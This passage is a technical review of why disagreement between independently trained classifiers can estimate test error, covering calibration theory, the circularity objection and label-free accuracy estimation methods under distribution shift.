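Jiang, Baek and Kolter built these observations into a simplified model with two classes. Each class has t_d dominant features and t_r rare ones. A share p_d of the inputs are dominant, each with n_d of its class's dominant features. The remaining share, p_r, are rare, each with n_r rare features. A network can learn c features in total. Because it learns common features more often, it ends up with c_d = p_d c/2 dominant features and c_r = p_r c/2 rare ones for each class.

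A network labels an input correctly if it knows at least one of the input's features, and otherwise guesses. Let C(a, b) be the number of ways to choose b items from a. The chance that a network knows none of a dominant input's features is

u_d = C(t_d − c_d, n_d) / C(t_d, n_d)

and u_r is the same expression for rare inputs. Half of all guesses are wrong, so the expected accuracy is

Acc = p_d (1 − u_d/2) + p_r (1 − u_r/2)

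Two networks agree if both know a feature of the input. If only one does, they agree half of the time. If neither does, they agree with some probability z, which is above ½ because networks that have learned similar features tend to make similar mistakes. Jiang, Baek and Kolter mostly use 0.9 when the networks share any feature and ½ when they share none. If z_d and z_r are the resulting averages for the two types of input, their formula for the expected agreement simplifies to

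Agr = p_d (1 − u_d + z_d u_d²) + p_r (1 − u_r + z_r u_r²)

For each type of input, agreement minus accuracy is u(zu − ½). Disagreement is therefore higher than error on inputs whose features most networks know, and lower on inputs whose features most networks miss. If guesses were independent, z would be ½ and the difference would be −u(1 − u)/2, which is zero only when u is 0 or 1, as in the easy-or-hard explanation. In the new model, the differences can also cancel out across inputs of intermediate difficulty, but only because networks tend to make the same wrong guesses.

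The simulations start from p_d = 0.7, c = 20, t_d = 20, t_r = 180, n_d = 5 and n_r = 10. The formulas then give:

| Inputs | Share of inputs | Chance of knowing no feature | Error | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dominant | 70% | 8.3% | 4.2% | 7.7% |
| Rare | 30% | 84.2% | 42.1% | 21.0% |
| All | 100% | 31.1% | 15.5% | 11.7% |

With 10 rare features per rare input, the excess disagreement on dominant inputs offsets only part of the shortfall on rare ones. With 20, the two nearly cancel, and the error is 13.4% and the disagreement rate 13.3%. With 40, the error falls to 9.9% while disagreement rises slightly to 13.6%.

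Jiang, Baek and Kolter found that agreement stayed close to accuracy over a wide range of values for p_d and c, but not when they changed only t_r or n_r. It was close again when they kept t_d at a fifth of t_r and n_d at a fifth of n_r. They suggest that natural images have roughly fixed ratios like these, and that the GDE follows from them.

The model does not assume calibration, but it needs other assumptions. The equality is approximate and depends on the feature counts and on the choice of 0.9 for correlated guesses. The model also describes which features networks learn but does not derive this from training. Extending it beyond two classes is difficult because several classes can share a feature, and a network's wrong guesses would then depend on which features it has learned.

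### Merged classes and colour groups

The model led Jiang, Baek and Kolter to two predictions about real networks. Merging classes should leave the proportions of dominant and rare features alone, so it should not affect the equality. Changing which images are in the dataset could alter those proportions and break it. They merged the ten CIFAR-10 classes into five, three or two larger ones, and separately sorted the images by how blue they are and divided them into five equal groups:

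| Dataset | Accuracy | Agreement | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten original classes | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| Five merged classes | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.04 |
| Three merged classes | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.04 |
| Two merged classes | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| Least blue fifth | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.08 |
| Second fifth | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.07 |
| Middle fifth | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.10 |
| Fourth fifth | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.05 |
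| Bluest fifth | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.05 |

Merging barely changed the difference, but the difference was clearly larger in three of the colour groups. Jiang, Baek and Kolter conclude that sorting by colour breaks the GDE. By the theorem, the vote shares must then be miscalibrated, even though the training and test images come from the same group.

The error rates also rose, which weakens the evidence. Disagreement is too low by about 18% to 26% of the error rate with the original or merged classes, and by about 15% to 24% in the colour groups, so the estimate did not get worse as a proportion of the error. The results come from six random seeds, and for the original ten classes the standard deviation of agreement was 0.07, more than the difference between any two of the gaps. Jiang, Baek and Kolter thought the least blue images looked the most varied, which would suggest more rare features, but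 the middle group had the largest gap.

### Bias and variance on single inputs

*It's an Alignment, Not a Trade-off* reports that an ensemble's squared bias and variance are nearly equal on inputs that the networks classify correctly, while on misclassified inputs the squared bias is larger than the variance. For one input, the squared bias is the squared distance between the ensemble's average probabilities and the true label, written as 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest. The variance is the average squared distance between each network's probabilities and the ensemble's average.

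The logarithms of the two quantities follow almost a straight line, where a slope of 1 would mean that they are proportional:

| Network and data | R² | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet, 8 layers, CIFAR-10 | 0.979 | 0.882 |
| ResNet, 56 layers, CIFAR-10 | 0.996 | 0.964 |
| ResNet, 110 layers, CIFAR-100 | 0.986 | 0.901 |
| ResNet, 50 layers, ImageNet | 0.977 | 0.897 |

The pattern occurs in large networks. It grew stronger as the networks became larger, and disappeared in an 8-layer ResNet with a sixteenth of the usual width.

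The section on the theorem showed that for votes, where each network gives probability 1 to its chosen class, the GDE holds if and only if the average squared bias (the Brier score) equals the average variance (the disagreement rate). But the measurements are of softmax probabilities, and votes cannot follow the same pattern on each input. For example, with two classes and 90% of the votes for the correct one, the squared bias is 0.02 and the variance is 0.18.

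If the ensemble's average probabilities are class-wise calibrated, the average squared bias exceeds the average variance by the uncertainty within a single network, which is the average of 1 − Σ_k p_k². A vote assigns probability 1 to a single class, so for votes this uncertainty is zero, the two averages are equal, and the GDE follows. For softmax probabilities, the two averages are nearly equal if the networks are very confident. The measured alignment is therefore expected if the ensembles are confident and calibrated, but it does not show that their votes are calibrated.

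The same paper gives a second derivation based on neural collapse. This is the tendency, late in training, of a network's last-layer activity to become the same for all training images of a class. The derivation assumes that test images deviate from this common point by random noise. With two classes, the squared bias is then at most about three times the variance. The ratio of squared bias to variance has no useful lower bound, because it falls towards zero as the classes move further apart, so the derivation does not explain why the two quantities should be equal.

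### Training methods that ignore the seed or the noise

If a convex loss has a unique minimum, as in logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, training to that minimum gives the same classifier whatever the seed. The disagreement rate is then zero, but the test error ε usually isn't. Every vote share is 0 or 1, so the CACE is 2ε. The gap between error and disagreement is ε, the largest that the bound of CACE/2 allows.

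Nakkiran and Bansal observed that retraining on the same data with new random choices can replace training on fresh data for neural networks and decision trees, but not for deterministic methods such as kernel regression, whose models disagree only when trained on separate samples.

Training classifiers on separate samples does not always make their disagreement rate equal their test error. In the example from the section on trained classifiers, one class is spread evenly from −3 to 1 and the other from −1 to 3. With plenty of data, logistic regression always puts its boundary close to 0, so two such classifiers almost never disagree, even when trained on separate samples. Yet each is wrong on 25% of inputs. A nearest-neighbour classifier has the same error rate, because half of the inputs lie in the overlap, where it is right half of the time. But two nearest-neighbour classifiers trained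 on separate samples also disagree on half of the inputs in the overlap, which is 25% of all inputs.

The nearest-neighbour classifier reproduces the randomness of the labels, while logistic regression averages it out. Nakkiran and Bansal limit their conjecture to classifiers that fit their training data perfectly, including any noise in the labels. When they added label noise to CIFAR-10, a network reproduced the noise in its test predictions only to the extent that it had already fitted the noisy training labels. Stronger regularization likewise kept the noise out of a kernel machine's training and test predictions on MNIST.

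Combining many classifiers has a similar effect. If every input belongs to class 0 with probability 0.9, a classifier that uses only the nearest neighbour errs on 18% of inputs, and two such classifiers disagree on 18%. Classifiers that take a majority vote among many neighbours almost always predict class 0, so two of them hardly ever disagree, but each is wrong on 10% of inputs. Nakkiran and Bansal found that ensembles of networks, random forests (which combine many decision trees) and classifiers that use several neighbours all tend towards the most likely label, so their related conjecture about how predictions reproduce label noise does not hold for these methods.

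### Lowering disagreement on purpose

Companies often want a retrained model to give the same answers as before, because changed predictions can disrupt systems built around the old model. They call disagreement between the two models churn, and researchers have developed training methods to reduce it, including some that remove part of the randomness in training. According to Jordan, one group found that fixing the initial weights reduces churn while fixing the data order has no effect, though another found that the data order matters more. Fixing every source of randomness would eliminate disagreement between runs without making the networks more accurate.

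A training method can break the equality even when it reduces error. With two classes, the average error rate of two networks is b + d/2, where b is the share of inputs that both get wrong and d is the share on which they disagree. Suppose error and disagreement both start at 10%, so b is 5%, and a new training method cuts disagreement to 4%. If b stays at 5%, the error falls to 7%. If the error stays at 10%, b must have risen to 8%. Disagreement underestimates the error by three sevenths in the first case and by three fifths in the second.

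*Model Agreement via Anchoring* proves that several common methods can make disagreement as small as desired. It studies models that predict numbers, and measures disagreement D as the average squared difference between two models' predictions. For models f₁ and f₂ with average f̄,

D(f₁, f₂) = 2 [MSE(f₁) + MSE(f₂) − 2 MSE(f̄)]

where MSE is the mean squared error. Disagreement therefore measures how much the models would gain from averaging their predictions. If they would gain nothing, they agree completely, however large their errors are. When the predictions and labels are all 0 or 1, this identity reduces to the formula b + d/2.

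One of these methods is stacking, which trains k separate models and fits a linear regression to combine their predictions. Let R_k be the expected squared error with k models. The expected disagreement between two independently built stacks is at most

4 (R_k − R_2k)

so it is small whenever doubling the number of models would barely reduce the error. The paper describes a case in which nearly all of the available models are useless, but a rare one is perfect. Until a stack is large enough to have a good chance of including the perfect model, doubling its size hardly helps. Two independent stacks then agree closely while both have large errors.

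The paper proves similar results for gradient boosting, which adds simple models one at a time to correct the remaining errors, and for neural networks and regression trees. The results for networks and trees assume that training finds nearly the best model of a given size. Two models then agree closely if doubling the size of the network or the depth of the tree would barely reduce the error. This can be true whether the error is high or low.

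## The objection that the estimate is circular

Disagreement matches test error for some combinations of data and training method but not for others. Checking whether the vote shares are calibrated can show which case applies, but this requires true labels, so Kirsch and Gal call the approach circular. They also argue that the theorem's "disagreement" measures more than differences between models, and they report an experiment in which calibration worsens as disagreement rises.

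### The argument from labels

The objection has three steps:

1. The theorem guarantees that disagreement equals error on a dataset only if the vote shares are calibrated on that dataset. Calibration on data like the training data is not enough if the new data are different.
2. Measuring calibration means comparing the vote shares with true labels, so it takes labels from the new dataset.
3. Anyone who has those labels can count the network's mistakes directly.

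Kirsch and Gal reject the assumption that calibration error stays the same across datasets, and they test it in an experiment. Under that assumption, one could skip the second step.

Checking the equality d = ε instead of calibration doesn't help. The disagreement rate d comes from unlabelled data, so the test error ε is the only unknown, and checking the equality means measuring ε. CACE is no easier to measure, because it is a more detailed quantity that adds up the deviations at every vote share.

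Kirsch and Gal also say that the equality follows trivially because class-aggregated calibration is such a strong assumption. Under this assumption, the vote share of the true label has the same distribution as the vote share of a randomly drawn network's label. The average of any function of the vote share is therefore the same for both labels, and the GDE is one case of this. For example, averaging −log q, where q is the vote share, shows that the ensemble's log loss equals its average entropy, −Σ_k q_k log q_k, which can also be computed without labels.

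Suppose the votes on every input of a two-class problem split 70/30. The entropy is 0.61 and the disagreement rate is 0.42, whatever the true labels are. If the majority is right on 70% of the inputs, the log loss is also 0.61 and the average network's error is also 0.42. If the majority is right on only half of them, the log loss is 0.78 and the error is 0.50. The votes are the same in both cases, so we need labels to tell which case we are in.

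### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Kirsch and Gal's second objection is that the disagreement rate in the theorem is really the ensemble's predicted error, which combines two sources of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the label itself. If a blurred picture could equally well show a cat or a dog, more training pictures won't settle which it is. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model hasn't learned, and more training data can reduce it. A network trained without pictures of hairless cats may be uncertain about one even though its label is clear.

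An ensemble of networks that output probabilities can separate the two. Suppose that every network gives "cat" a probability of 0.5 for an ambiguous picture, while for an unfamiliar picture half of the networks are certain of "cat" and half are certain of "dog":

| | Ambiguous picture | Unfamiliar picture |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability of "cat" | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Entropy of the average probabilities | 0.69 | 0.69 |
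| Average entropy of a single network | 0.69 | 0 |
| Difference | 0 | 0.69 |

The difference in the last row is the mutual information between the predicted label and the choice of network. It is zero when all the networks give the same probabilities. Researchers in active learning use it to choose which inputs people should label next, since labels help most where the model's uncertainty comes from a lack of training data. Kirsch and Gal consider it the proper measure of disagreement between models.

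Votes hide this distinction because they show all of the ensemble's uncertainty as differences between networks. If tiny differences decide how each network votes on the ambiguous picture, about half of the networks will vote for each class. Two networks will then disagree half the time on both pictures.

The disagreement rate reflects both noisy labels and unfamiliar inputs, which is an advantage for estimating error. Any classifier is wrong half of the time on pictures that are equally likely to be cats or dogs, but mutual information would wrongly give an error estimate of zero. The circularity objection matters more for deciding when to trust a model. High disagreement can come from noisy labels, on which the ensemble may be perfectly calibrated, or from unfamiliar inputs, where Kirsch and Gal expect calibration to get worse. The disagreement rate alone cannot distinguish these two causes.

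### Calibration as disagreement rises

To test whether calibration deteriorates, Kirsch and Gal trained 25 Wide-ResNets on CIFAR-10, each for 350 passes through the data. These are 28-layer ResNets with ten times the usual width. The main test used CINIC-10, which combines CIFAR-10 images with shrunken ImageNet images of the same ten classes.

For each test image, they calculated the predicted error, 1 − Σ_k q_k², from the ensemble's probabilities. They then built up a set of images, adding those with the lowest predicted error first. At each stage, they measured ECE, CACE, CWCE and the gap between error and predicted error on all the images added so far.

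All three calibration errors rose as more images were added to the set. But the gap levelled off, and test error rose almost linearly with predicted error, apart from a roughly constant offset. Kirsch and Gal conclude that the close relationship between error and disagreement is real, but that calibration error cannot explain it.

They repeated the test with ordinary ensembles, which average the networks' probabilities. These ensembles were better calibrated than the voting ones, possibly because a network's probabilities are better calibrated than its all-or-nothing vote. Their error, measured for a label drawn at random from the averaged probabilities rather than for the top label, was higher overall but lower on images with a small predicted error.

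The final version of the note adds results for the ordinary CIFAR-10 test images, ImageNet and pictures in unfamiliar styles. Calibration again worsened as the predicted error rose, so the pattern does not depend on a change in the data. Sorting the images by mutual information gave similar curves. Kirsch and Gal suggest this is because few of the images have ambiguous labels, so most of the disagreement reflects gaps in what the networks have learned.

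### What the experiment rules out

A fully calibrated ensemble would have a value of zero on every calibration measure at every stage of this test, apart from sampling error. The predicted error depends only on the vector of probabilities, so each threshold keeps or removes all inputs with the same vector together, which leaves the ensemble calibrated on the inputs that remain. The rising curves therefore show that the 25-network ensemble is not fully calibrated.

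Class-aggregated calibration, which is all the theorem needs, is less robust. It can hold for a whole dataset and fail on a part chosen by predicted error. Here is an example with four classes, in which each row of inputs makes up half of the data:

| Vote shares | How often each class is correct | Disagreement rate | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 | 50%, 50%, 0%, 0% | 0.66 | 0.60 |
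| 0.4, 0.25, 0.25, 0.1 | 20%, 25%, 25%, 30% | 0.705 | 0.765 |

Over both halves together, classes with a vote share of 0.4 are correct 40% of the time, and those with shares of 0.25 and 0.1 are correct 25% and 10% of the time. So CACE is zero, and error and disagreement both average 0.6825. But the first half by itself has a CACE of 0.4, and its disagreement rate is 0.06 above its error.

The theorem concerns the last point on Kirsch and Gal's curves, where the set includes every image. CACE rises towards that point, so it isn't zero there, and the theorem does not guarantee that disagreement equals test error for this ensemble. But the equality requires only that one weighted sum of the deviations be zero. Positive and negative deviations can both grow and still largely cancel in that sum, so CACE can rise while the gap stays level.

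Two features of the experiment make it weaker evidence against the theorem. First, the theorem concerns the vote shares over all the networks that training could produce, and 25 networks only approximate them. The share among 25 networks has a standard deviation of 0.1 if the true share is 0.5, and zero if all possible networks agree. Even if the full population were perfectly calibrated, the measured calibration error would tend to rise as images with more disagreement entered the set. Second, the error predicted from votes includes the chance of drawing the same network twice, which makes it 4% lower than the average disagreement between two different networks.

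Second, the curves are cumulative, which helps flatten the gap. Kirsch and Gal point out that the flattening is not due to a shortage of images with high predicted error, because the first group has 50,000 images and each later step adds about 10,000. Still, if the gap were 0.02 in the first group and 0.08 among the next 10,000 images, the combined gap would rise only to 0.03. The calibration errors rise even though they are cumulative too.

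The offset between error and predicted error probably comes in part from images on which all the networks make the same mistake. The predicted error on these images is zero, so each one adds to the offset. A constant offset matters most when disagreement is low. If it were 0.02, an error of 0.04 would be predicted as 0.02, while an error of 0.22 would be predicted as 0.20.

### How Jiang and colleagues reply

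In the final version of their paper, revised in May 2022, Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that verifying calibration requires labels, and so concede the second step of the circularity argument. They also state that their estimate is guaranteed only if one knows in advance that the training procedure produces well-calibrated ensembles. The theorem therefore explains why disagreement can match error, but it does not guarantee that the two will match on a new dataset.

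Their main defence is that ensembles can be assumed to be calibrated on data like the training data, because many earlier experiments found that they were. In a summary published in March 2022, Jiang and Baek similarly call it well known that ensembles are calibrated on the training distribution. If that is right, a new estimate can rely on the labels used in past experiments and needs no new labels.

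This answers the circularity argument for familiar data, but only approximately. Much of the earlier evidence concerns averaged probabilities and the top label, not vote shares. In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, disagreement underestimated test error by about a tenth when the networks were trained on the same data. They also list failures on familiar data, such as accurate fully connected networks on MNIST.

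The presumption is also safest on familiar data, where it saves little labelling because people who have labelled training data can usually set some aside for testing. By the usual formula for a sample proportion, about 400 labels are enough to estimate test error to within five percentage points at 95% confidence, which is less than 1% of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. Doing without test labels matters more when labels are scarce, or when someone wants to compare many training settings without repeatedly using the same test set. Past results on familiar data support the presumption much less for data from a new source, where no labels may exist.

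Past experiments could also justify the equality directly. If error and disagreement have matched in many similar cases, one can expect them to match again without assuming calibration. This is a weaker assumption than calibration, since the equality can hold when calibration fails. Calibration is still useful as an explanation because it gives researchers something to study when the match fails.

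The third reply is that CACE is a loose bound on the gap between error and disagreement. Jiang and colleagues found it to be about three to ten times as large as the actual gap, and they suspect that larger ensembles would lower CACE, especially on CIFAR-100. A rise in CACE therefore need not mean that the estimate has become worse, which answers the inference from Kirsch and Gal's experiment.

However, a loose bound provides little assurance. For CIFAR-100 networks that differed only in their initial weights, the disagreement rate was 0.595 and CACE was 0.382. Even with the tighter limit of CACE/2, the error could be anywhere between 0.40 and 0.79. The measured error was 0.68. A few hundred labelled images would have told us more about the error than the disagreement rate and CACE together.

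None of these replies addresses the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. The theorem does not depend on that distinction, because test error includes mistakes from both.

### Later responses

Kirsch and Gal changed the emphasis of their claim between versions. The first version says calibration deteriorates under distribution shift. The version published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2022 says calibration can deteriorate as disagreement increases, which also covers their results on familiar data. Both versions say the theorem itself is correct.

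Later theory has not removed the need for labels. *It's an Alignment, Not a Trade-off* also assumes calibration to derive the equality, and checking that assumption on new data would still require labels.

The objection does not apply when researchers use calibration to explain results on labelled data. For example, the purpose of Jordan's formula for how much test error varies between training runs is to understand that variation, not to avoid the need for labels.

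*ODP-Bench* concludes that agreement between models does not necessarily depend on calibration to predict performance. It uses agreement to rank models by accuracy on unfamiliar images. The rank correlation was 0.979 on RxRx1, a collection of microscope images of cells, and 0.926 on ImageNet-R, which contains drawings and other renditions of ImageNet classes, even though the calibration error (CACE) was much higher on RxRx1.

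Two datasets are a small sample, and disagreement can rank models well without giving the right error rates. Someone choosing between models could therefore rely on disagreement without checking calibration, but would need to check it before using disagreement to decide whether a model is accurate enough to use.

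## Estimating error when the data change

Calibration tends to get worse when a classifier is used on a new kind of data, and checking it requires labels, so the theorem on disagreement gives little assurance. After such a shift, the disagreement rate stays close to the test error in some experiments but is less than a third of the test error in others. Researchers have therefore looked for estimates that rest on other assumptions.

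### Photographs, art, cartoons and sketches

Jiang and colleagues tested the equality on PACS, a collection of pictures of the same seven classes in four styles: photographs, art, cartoons and sketches. For each style, they trained five pairs of 50-layer ResNets and tested them on all four styles. Both networks in a pair learned from the same 80% of the images and differed only in their random choices. The networks in this table started from weights pretrained on ImageNet, so only their last layers had different initial weights:

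| Trained on | Tested on | Test error | Disagreement rate | CACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartoons | Photographs | 0.136 | 0.133 | 0.058 |
| Cartoons | Art | 0.256 | 0.253 | 0.112 |
| Art | Sketches | 0.387 | 0.364 | 0.237 |
| Photographs | Art | 0.332 | 0.265 | 0.294 |
| Sketches | Photographs | 0.520 | 0.291 | 0.525 |
| Photographs | Cartoons | 0.672 | 0.210 | 1.073 |
| Photographs | Sketches | 0.718 | 0.250 | 0.851 |

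The estimate is almost perfect for networks trained on cartoons and tested on art, but it is less than a third of the true error for networks trained on photographs and tested on cartoons. Disagreement also fails to rank the new styles correctly by error. The photograph networks disagreed less on cartoons than on art, although they made twice as many mistakes on cartoons.

The estimate fails because disagreement reveals only the mistakes that vary between runs, and these networks share most of theirs. Two networks trained on photographs agree on 79% of the cartoons, but each is right on only 33%, so they must give the same wrong label to at least 46% of them, which is more than two thirds of each network's mistakes. The networks probably make the same mistakes because they rely on the same cues, such as realistic colour and texture, which work for photographs but mislead them on drawings.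 Training with another random seed does not help much if the cue comes from the training data or from pretrained weights that both networks share.

Networks trained on cartoons may have to rely more on shapes, which photographs also have. This would explain why the equality holds when networks are trained on cartoons and tested on photographs, but not the other way around. Contrary to their expectation, Jiang and colleagues found that pretrained networks often came closer to the equality under a shift than networks with random initial weights, so pretraining is not the whole explanation.

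CACE is largest where the estimate is worst, as expected from the theorem. But the CACE values are rough, computed from only ten networks and ten bins. For the shift from photographs to sketches, the gap of 0.468 is larger than CACE/2, which would be impossible if the values were exact.

A single pair of networks is also less informative after a shift. Jordan found that networks trained from different seeds have almost the same true accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 and ImageNet data, but differ much more when the test distribution differs from the training distribution. Similarly, for PACS networks trained on photographs, the standard deviation of test error was 1.1 percentage points on photographs and 7.7 points on sketches. The standard deviation of the disagreement rate was 1.3 points on photographs and 13.5 points on sketches.

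### Why no method works for every shift

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that every label-free estimate depends on an assumption about the classifier or the shift. Suppose we know everything about the old data and its labels, and everything about the new data except its labels. We can work out the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier on the new data if and only if our assumptions determine how likely each label is for each new input. This is because a method that worked for every classifier would reveal the labels. We could change a classifier's answer on one group of inputs and see whether its estimated accuracy went up.

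Their example compares two common assumptions, and a simplified version with patients shows the problem. In one hospital, half of the patients have a disease. A symptom occurs in 90% of the ill patients and 30% of the healthy ones, and a classifier diagnoses the disease whenever it sees the symptom. Its error is 20%. In a second hospital, 78% of patients have the symptom. There are at least two possible explanations:

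- The disease is more common there, but produces the symptom as often as before (label shift). Then 80% of the patients are ill, and the error is 14%.
- The symptom is more common there, but patients with and without it are as likely to be ill as before (covariate shift). Then the error is 22%.

The unlabelled data are identical in both cases, so any method that gives the right answer under one assumption gives the wrong answer under the other.

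The estimates may still be useful, since real shifts may have regularities that a method can exploit. But good results on past shifts support a method only for similar shifts.

### Average confidence

The simplest alternative to disagreement needs only one network. We average its confidence in its top label over the new inputs and use the result as an estimate of its accuracy. If the average is 0.83, the estimated error is 17%. The method assumes that average confidence equals accuracy on the new data. Top-label calibration on those data guarantees this, but the two can also be equal without it, because overconfidence on some inputs can offset underconfidence on others.

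Researchers usually apply temperature scaling first, using labels from the old data. Garg and colleagues found that this reduced the method's average error on distorted CIFAR-100 images from 23.6 to 13.1 percentage points, which is still large.

A variant called difference of confidences starts from the measured accuracy on old data and subtracts the fall in average confidence. If accuracy was 90% and average confidence fell from 0.94 to 0.84, the estimate is 80%. This corrects for overconfidence that is equal on the old and new data, but assumes that accuracy and confidence fall by the same amount. In most of Garg and colleagues' tests, the method was only slightly better than average confidence after temperature scaling.

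### Average thresholded confidence

Garg and colleagues propose counting confident predictions instead of averaging their confidence:

1. Give each prediction a score. This can be the confidence in the top label or the negative entropy, Σ_k p_k log p_k, which is highest when one class has all the probability.
2. On labelled old data that the network did not train on, choose a threshold t so that the share of inputs with scores below t equals the error rate.
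3. Estimate the error on the new data as the share of new inputs with scores below t.

If a network is wrong on 10% of the old inputs, for example, t is the score that 10% of them fall below. If 35% of the new inputs fall below t, the estimated error is 35%. The method assumes only that the number of new inputs below t equals the number the network gets wrong, not that they are the same inputs.

This table gives the average absolute difference between estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points. The confidence methods use temperature scaling, and the thresholded method uses negative entropy. Disagreement comes from two networks trained on the same data:

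| Old data and kind of shift | Average confidence | Disagreement | Thresholded confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, newly collected images | 6.9 | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| CIFAR-10, distorted images | 11.9 | 6.6 | 3.9 |
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 6.0 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| ImageNet, distorted images | 8.5 | 6.3 | 4.9 |
| Amazon reviews | 2.4 | 17.9 | 1.6 |
| 17 classes of living things, familiar subgroups | 10.5 | 9.9 | 4.2 |
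| 17 classes of living things, new subgroups | 26.1 | 23.5 | 11.4 |
| 26 classes of objects, new subgroups | 29.9 | 29.6 | 18.3 |

Disagreement estimates error about as well as average confidence on most of the image shifts, and better on some. It does far worse on Amazon reviews, where Garg and colleagues fine-tuned a small pretrained language model. Two fine-tuned copies of the same model may disagree too rarely.

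All three methods estimate error poorly on new subgroups. In these tests, the classes stay the same but the test images show kinds of animal or object that were absent from training, as when a dog classifier is tested only on unfamiliar breeds. Thresholded confidence is still the best of the three, but its estimates are off by an average of 18 points, which is too much for most decisions about whether to use a classifier.

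Garg and colleagues prove that their method works in a simplified case that resembles the PACS failure. Each input has a reliable feature, which always indicates the right class but varies in strength, and a misleading cue, which matches the class in most of the old data. A linear classifier that uses both makes mistakes only when the cue indicates the wrong class and the reliable feature is weak. Its confidence never falls below the threshold when the cue indicates the right class. Mistakes and low-confidence inputs therefore increase in proportion to the number of inputs with a wrong cue. Average confidence and disagreement failed in a simulation of this case because the classifier was poorly calibrated.

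The proof requires the reliable feature to keep the same range of strengths. If the strongest examples disappear from the new data, thresholded confidence overestimates accuracy.

### Agreement-on-the-line

The methods above treat each network separately. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, instead use a pattern across many networks. Miller and colleagues had shown in 2021 that, for many shifts, networks' accuracies on old and new data lie close to a straight line after a change of scale. This line can be used to estimate a network's accuracy on the new data from its accuracy on the old, but fitting it requires labels for the new data. Baek and colleagues found that rates of agreement between pairs of networks often lie on almost the same line. Measuring agreement requires no labels, so the line can be estimated without labels for the new data.

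The change of scale is the probit function, Φ⁻¹. It turns a probability p into the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p, so 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes 1.28. Let Agr be the rate of agreement, which is one minus the disagreement rate. For networks h_i and h_j, the method finds the slope a and intercept b that minimize

Σ_{i<j} [Φ⁻¹(Agr_new(h_i, h_j)) − a Φ⁻¹(Agr_old(h_i, h_j)) − b]²

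and then estimates the new accuracy of each network h from

Φ⁻¹(Acc_new(h)) = a Φ⁻¹(Acc_old(h)) + b

For CIFAR-10 images with artificial fog, Baek and colleagues used agreement between networks to estimate a line with slope a = 0.870 and intercept b = −0.239. An accuracy of 90% on clean images has a probit of 1.28. The line gives 0.870 × 1.28 − 0.239 = 0.88, which corresponds to an accuracy of 81% in fog. The line fitted to the true accuracies has a slope of 0.834 and an intercept of −0.228, and gives 80%.

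This simple version, which Baek and colleagues call ALine-S, gives the same estimate to any two networks with the same old accuracy. A second version, ALine-D, also uses how often each network agrees with the others on the new data. For every pair, the average probit of the two new accuracies should equal

Φ⁻¹(Agr_new) + a × (average probit of the two old accuracies − Φ⁻¹(Agr_old))

Suppose two networks are each 90% accurate on clean images, and agree on 91% of the clean images and 80% of the foggy ones. With the same slope, the formula gives 0.84 + 0.870 × (1.28 − 1.34) = 0.79, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 79%. This is lower than the 81% from the line because the pair agrees less in fog than the line predicts. With at least three networks, there are enough of these equations to solve for each network's accuracy by least squares.

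The method needs agreement to fall with the shift in the same way as accuracy does, but the two don't have to be equal on either kind of data. The networks can therefore have different designs, which the theorem on disagreement does not allow. They can even be snapshots of one network at different points in its training. With snapshots alone, the estimates were off by an average of 2.2 points on CIFAR-10.1, a newly collected version of the CIFAR-10 test set, and 3.6 points on ImageNet-V2.

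Baek and colleagues compared the methods on collections of at least 50 networks. The first column of numbers shows how closely agreement followed a line, and the others give the average error in percentage points:

| New data | R² of agreement | ALine-D | Thresholded confidence | Plain agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.997 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 6.0 |
| CIFAR-10.2, another new test set | 0.996 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 5.4 |
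| ImageNet-V2 | 0.993 | 2.1 | 1.1 | 6.7 |
| Satellite images (FMoW) | 0.995 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 9.0 |
| Tissue slides (Camelyon17) | 0.226 | 5.5 | 11.9 | 6.8 |
| Wildlife cameras (iWildCam) | 0.424 | 5.0 | 12.1 | 7.4 |

ALine-D's advantage over thresholded confidence is small on the first four shifts. It is larger for inaccurate networks, for which thresholded confidence tends to give poor accuracy estimates. On tissue slides and wildlife photographs, neither agreement nor accuracy followed a line, so a user could have seen from the agreement alone, without labels, that ALine-D's estimates were doubtful.

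Even when agreement closely follows a line, the slope can differ from the slope for accuracy. On CIFAR-10.2, agreement followed a line almost perfectly, but its slope was 0.839 while the slope for accuracy was 0.768. The difference was statistically significant, and the estimates were the least accurate of the four good fits. Detecting the difference would have required labels. The link between the two lines has been observed on many datasets, but no theory establishes when it holds. For other kinds of classifier, such as random forests and kernel machines, Baek and colleagues found that agreement could follow a line with the wrong slope.

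### Fine-tuned foundation models

Foundation models are large models pretrained on broad data and then adapted to particular tasks. If the adaptation is brief, several copies of one model may make nearly the same mistakes on new data. Their agreement would then stay high while accuracy fell, so agreement-on-the-line would overestimate accuracy.

*Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) tested three ways to make the copies differ: starting each with different random weights in its last layer (the head), giving each the training data in a different order, and training each on a different random 10% of the data. The image experiments used CLIP, a model pretrained on images with captions, and usually trained only the head. The text experiments fine-tuned all the weights of two small language models, GPT2-Medium and OPT-125M.

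Only random heads reliably brought the agreement line close to the accuracy line. With the other two methods, agreement also followed a line, but one too close to the diagonal, where new and old agreement are equal. A close fit therefore gave no warning. The table shows the average error of ALine-D as a percentage of the true score:

| What differs between copies | Distorted CIFAR-10 images | Questions about Amazon reviews | Questions about Reddit posts | Sentence pairs (SNLI) |
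|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial weights of the head | 14.6 | 6.3 | 3.5 | 11.7 |
| Order of the data | 37.0 | 10.3 | 9.6 | 15.4 |
| Choice of training data | 35.9 | 16.2 | 13.9 | 15.5 |

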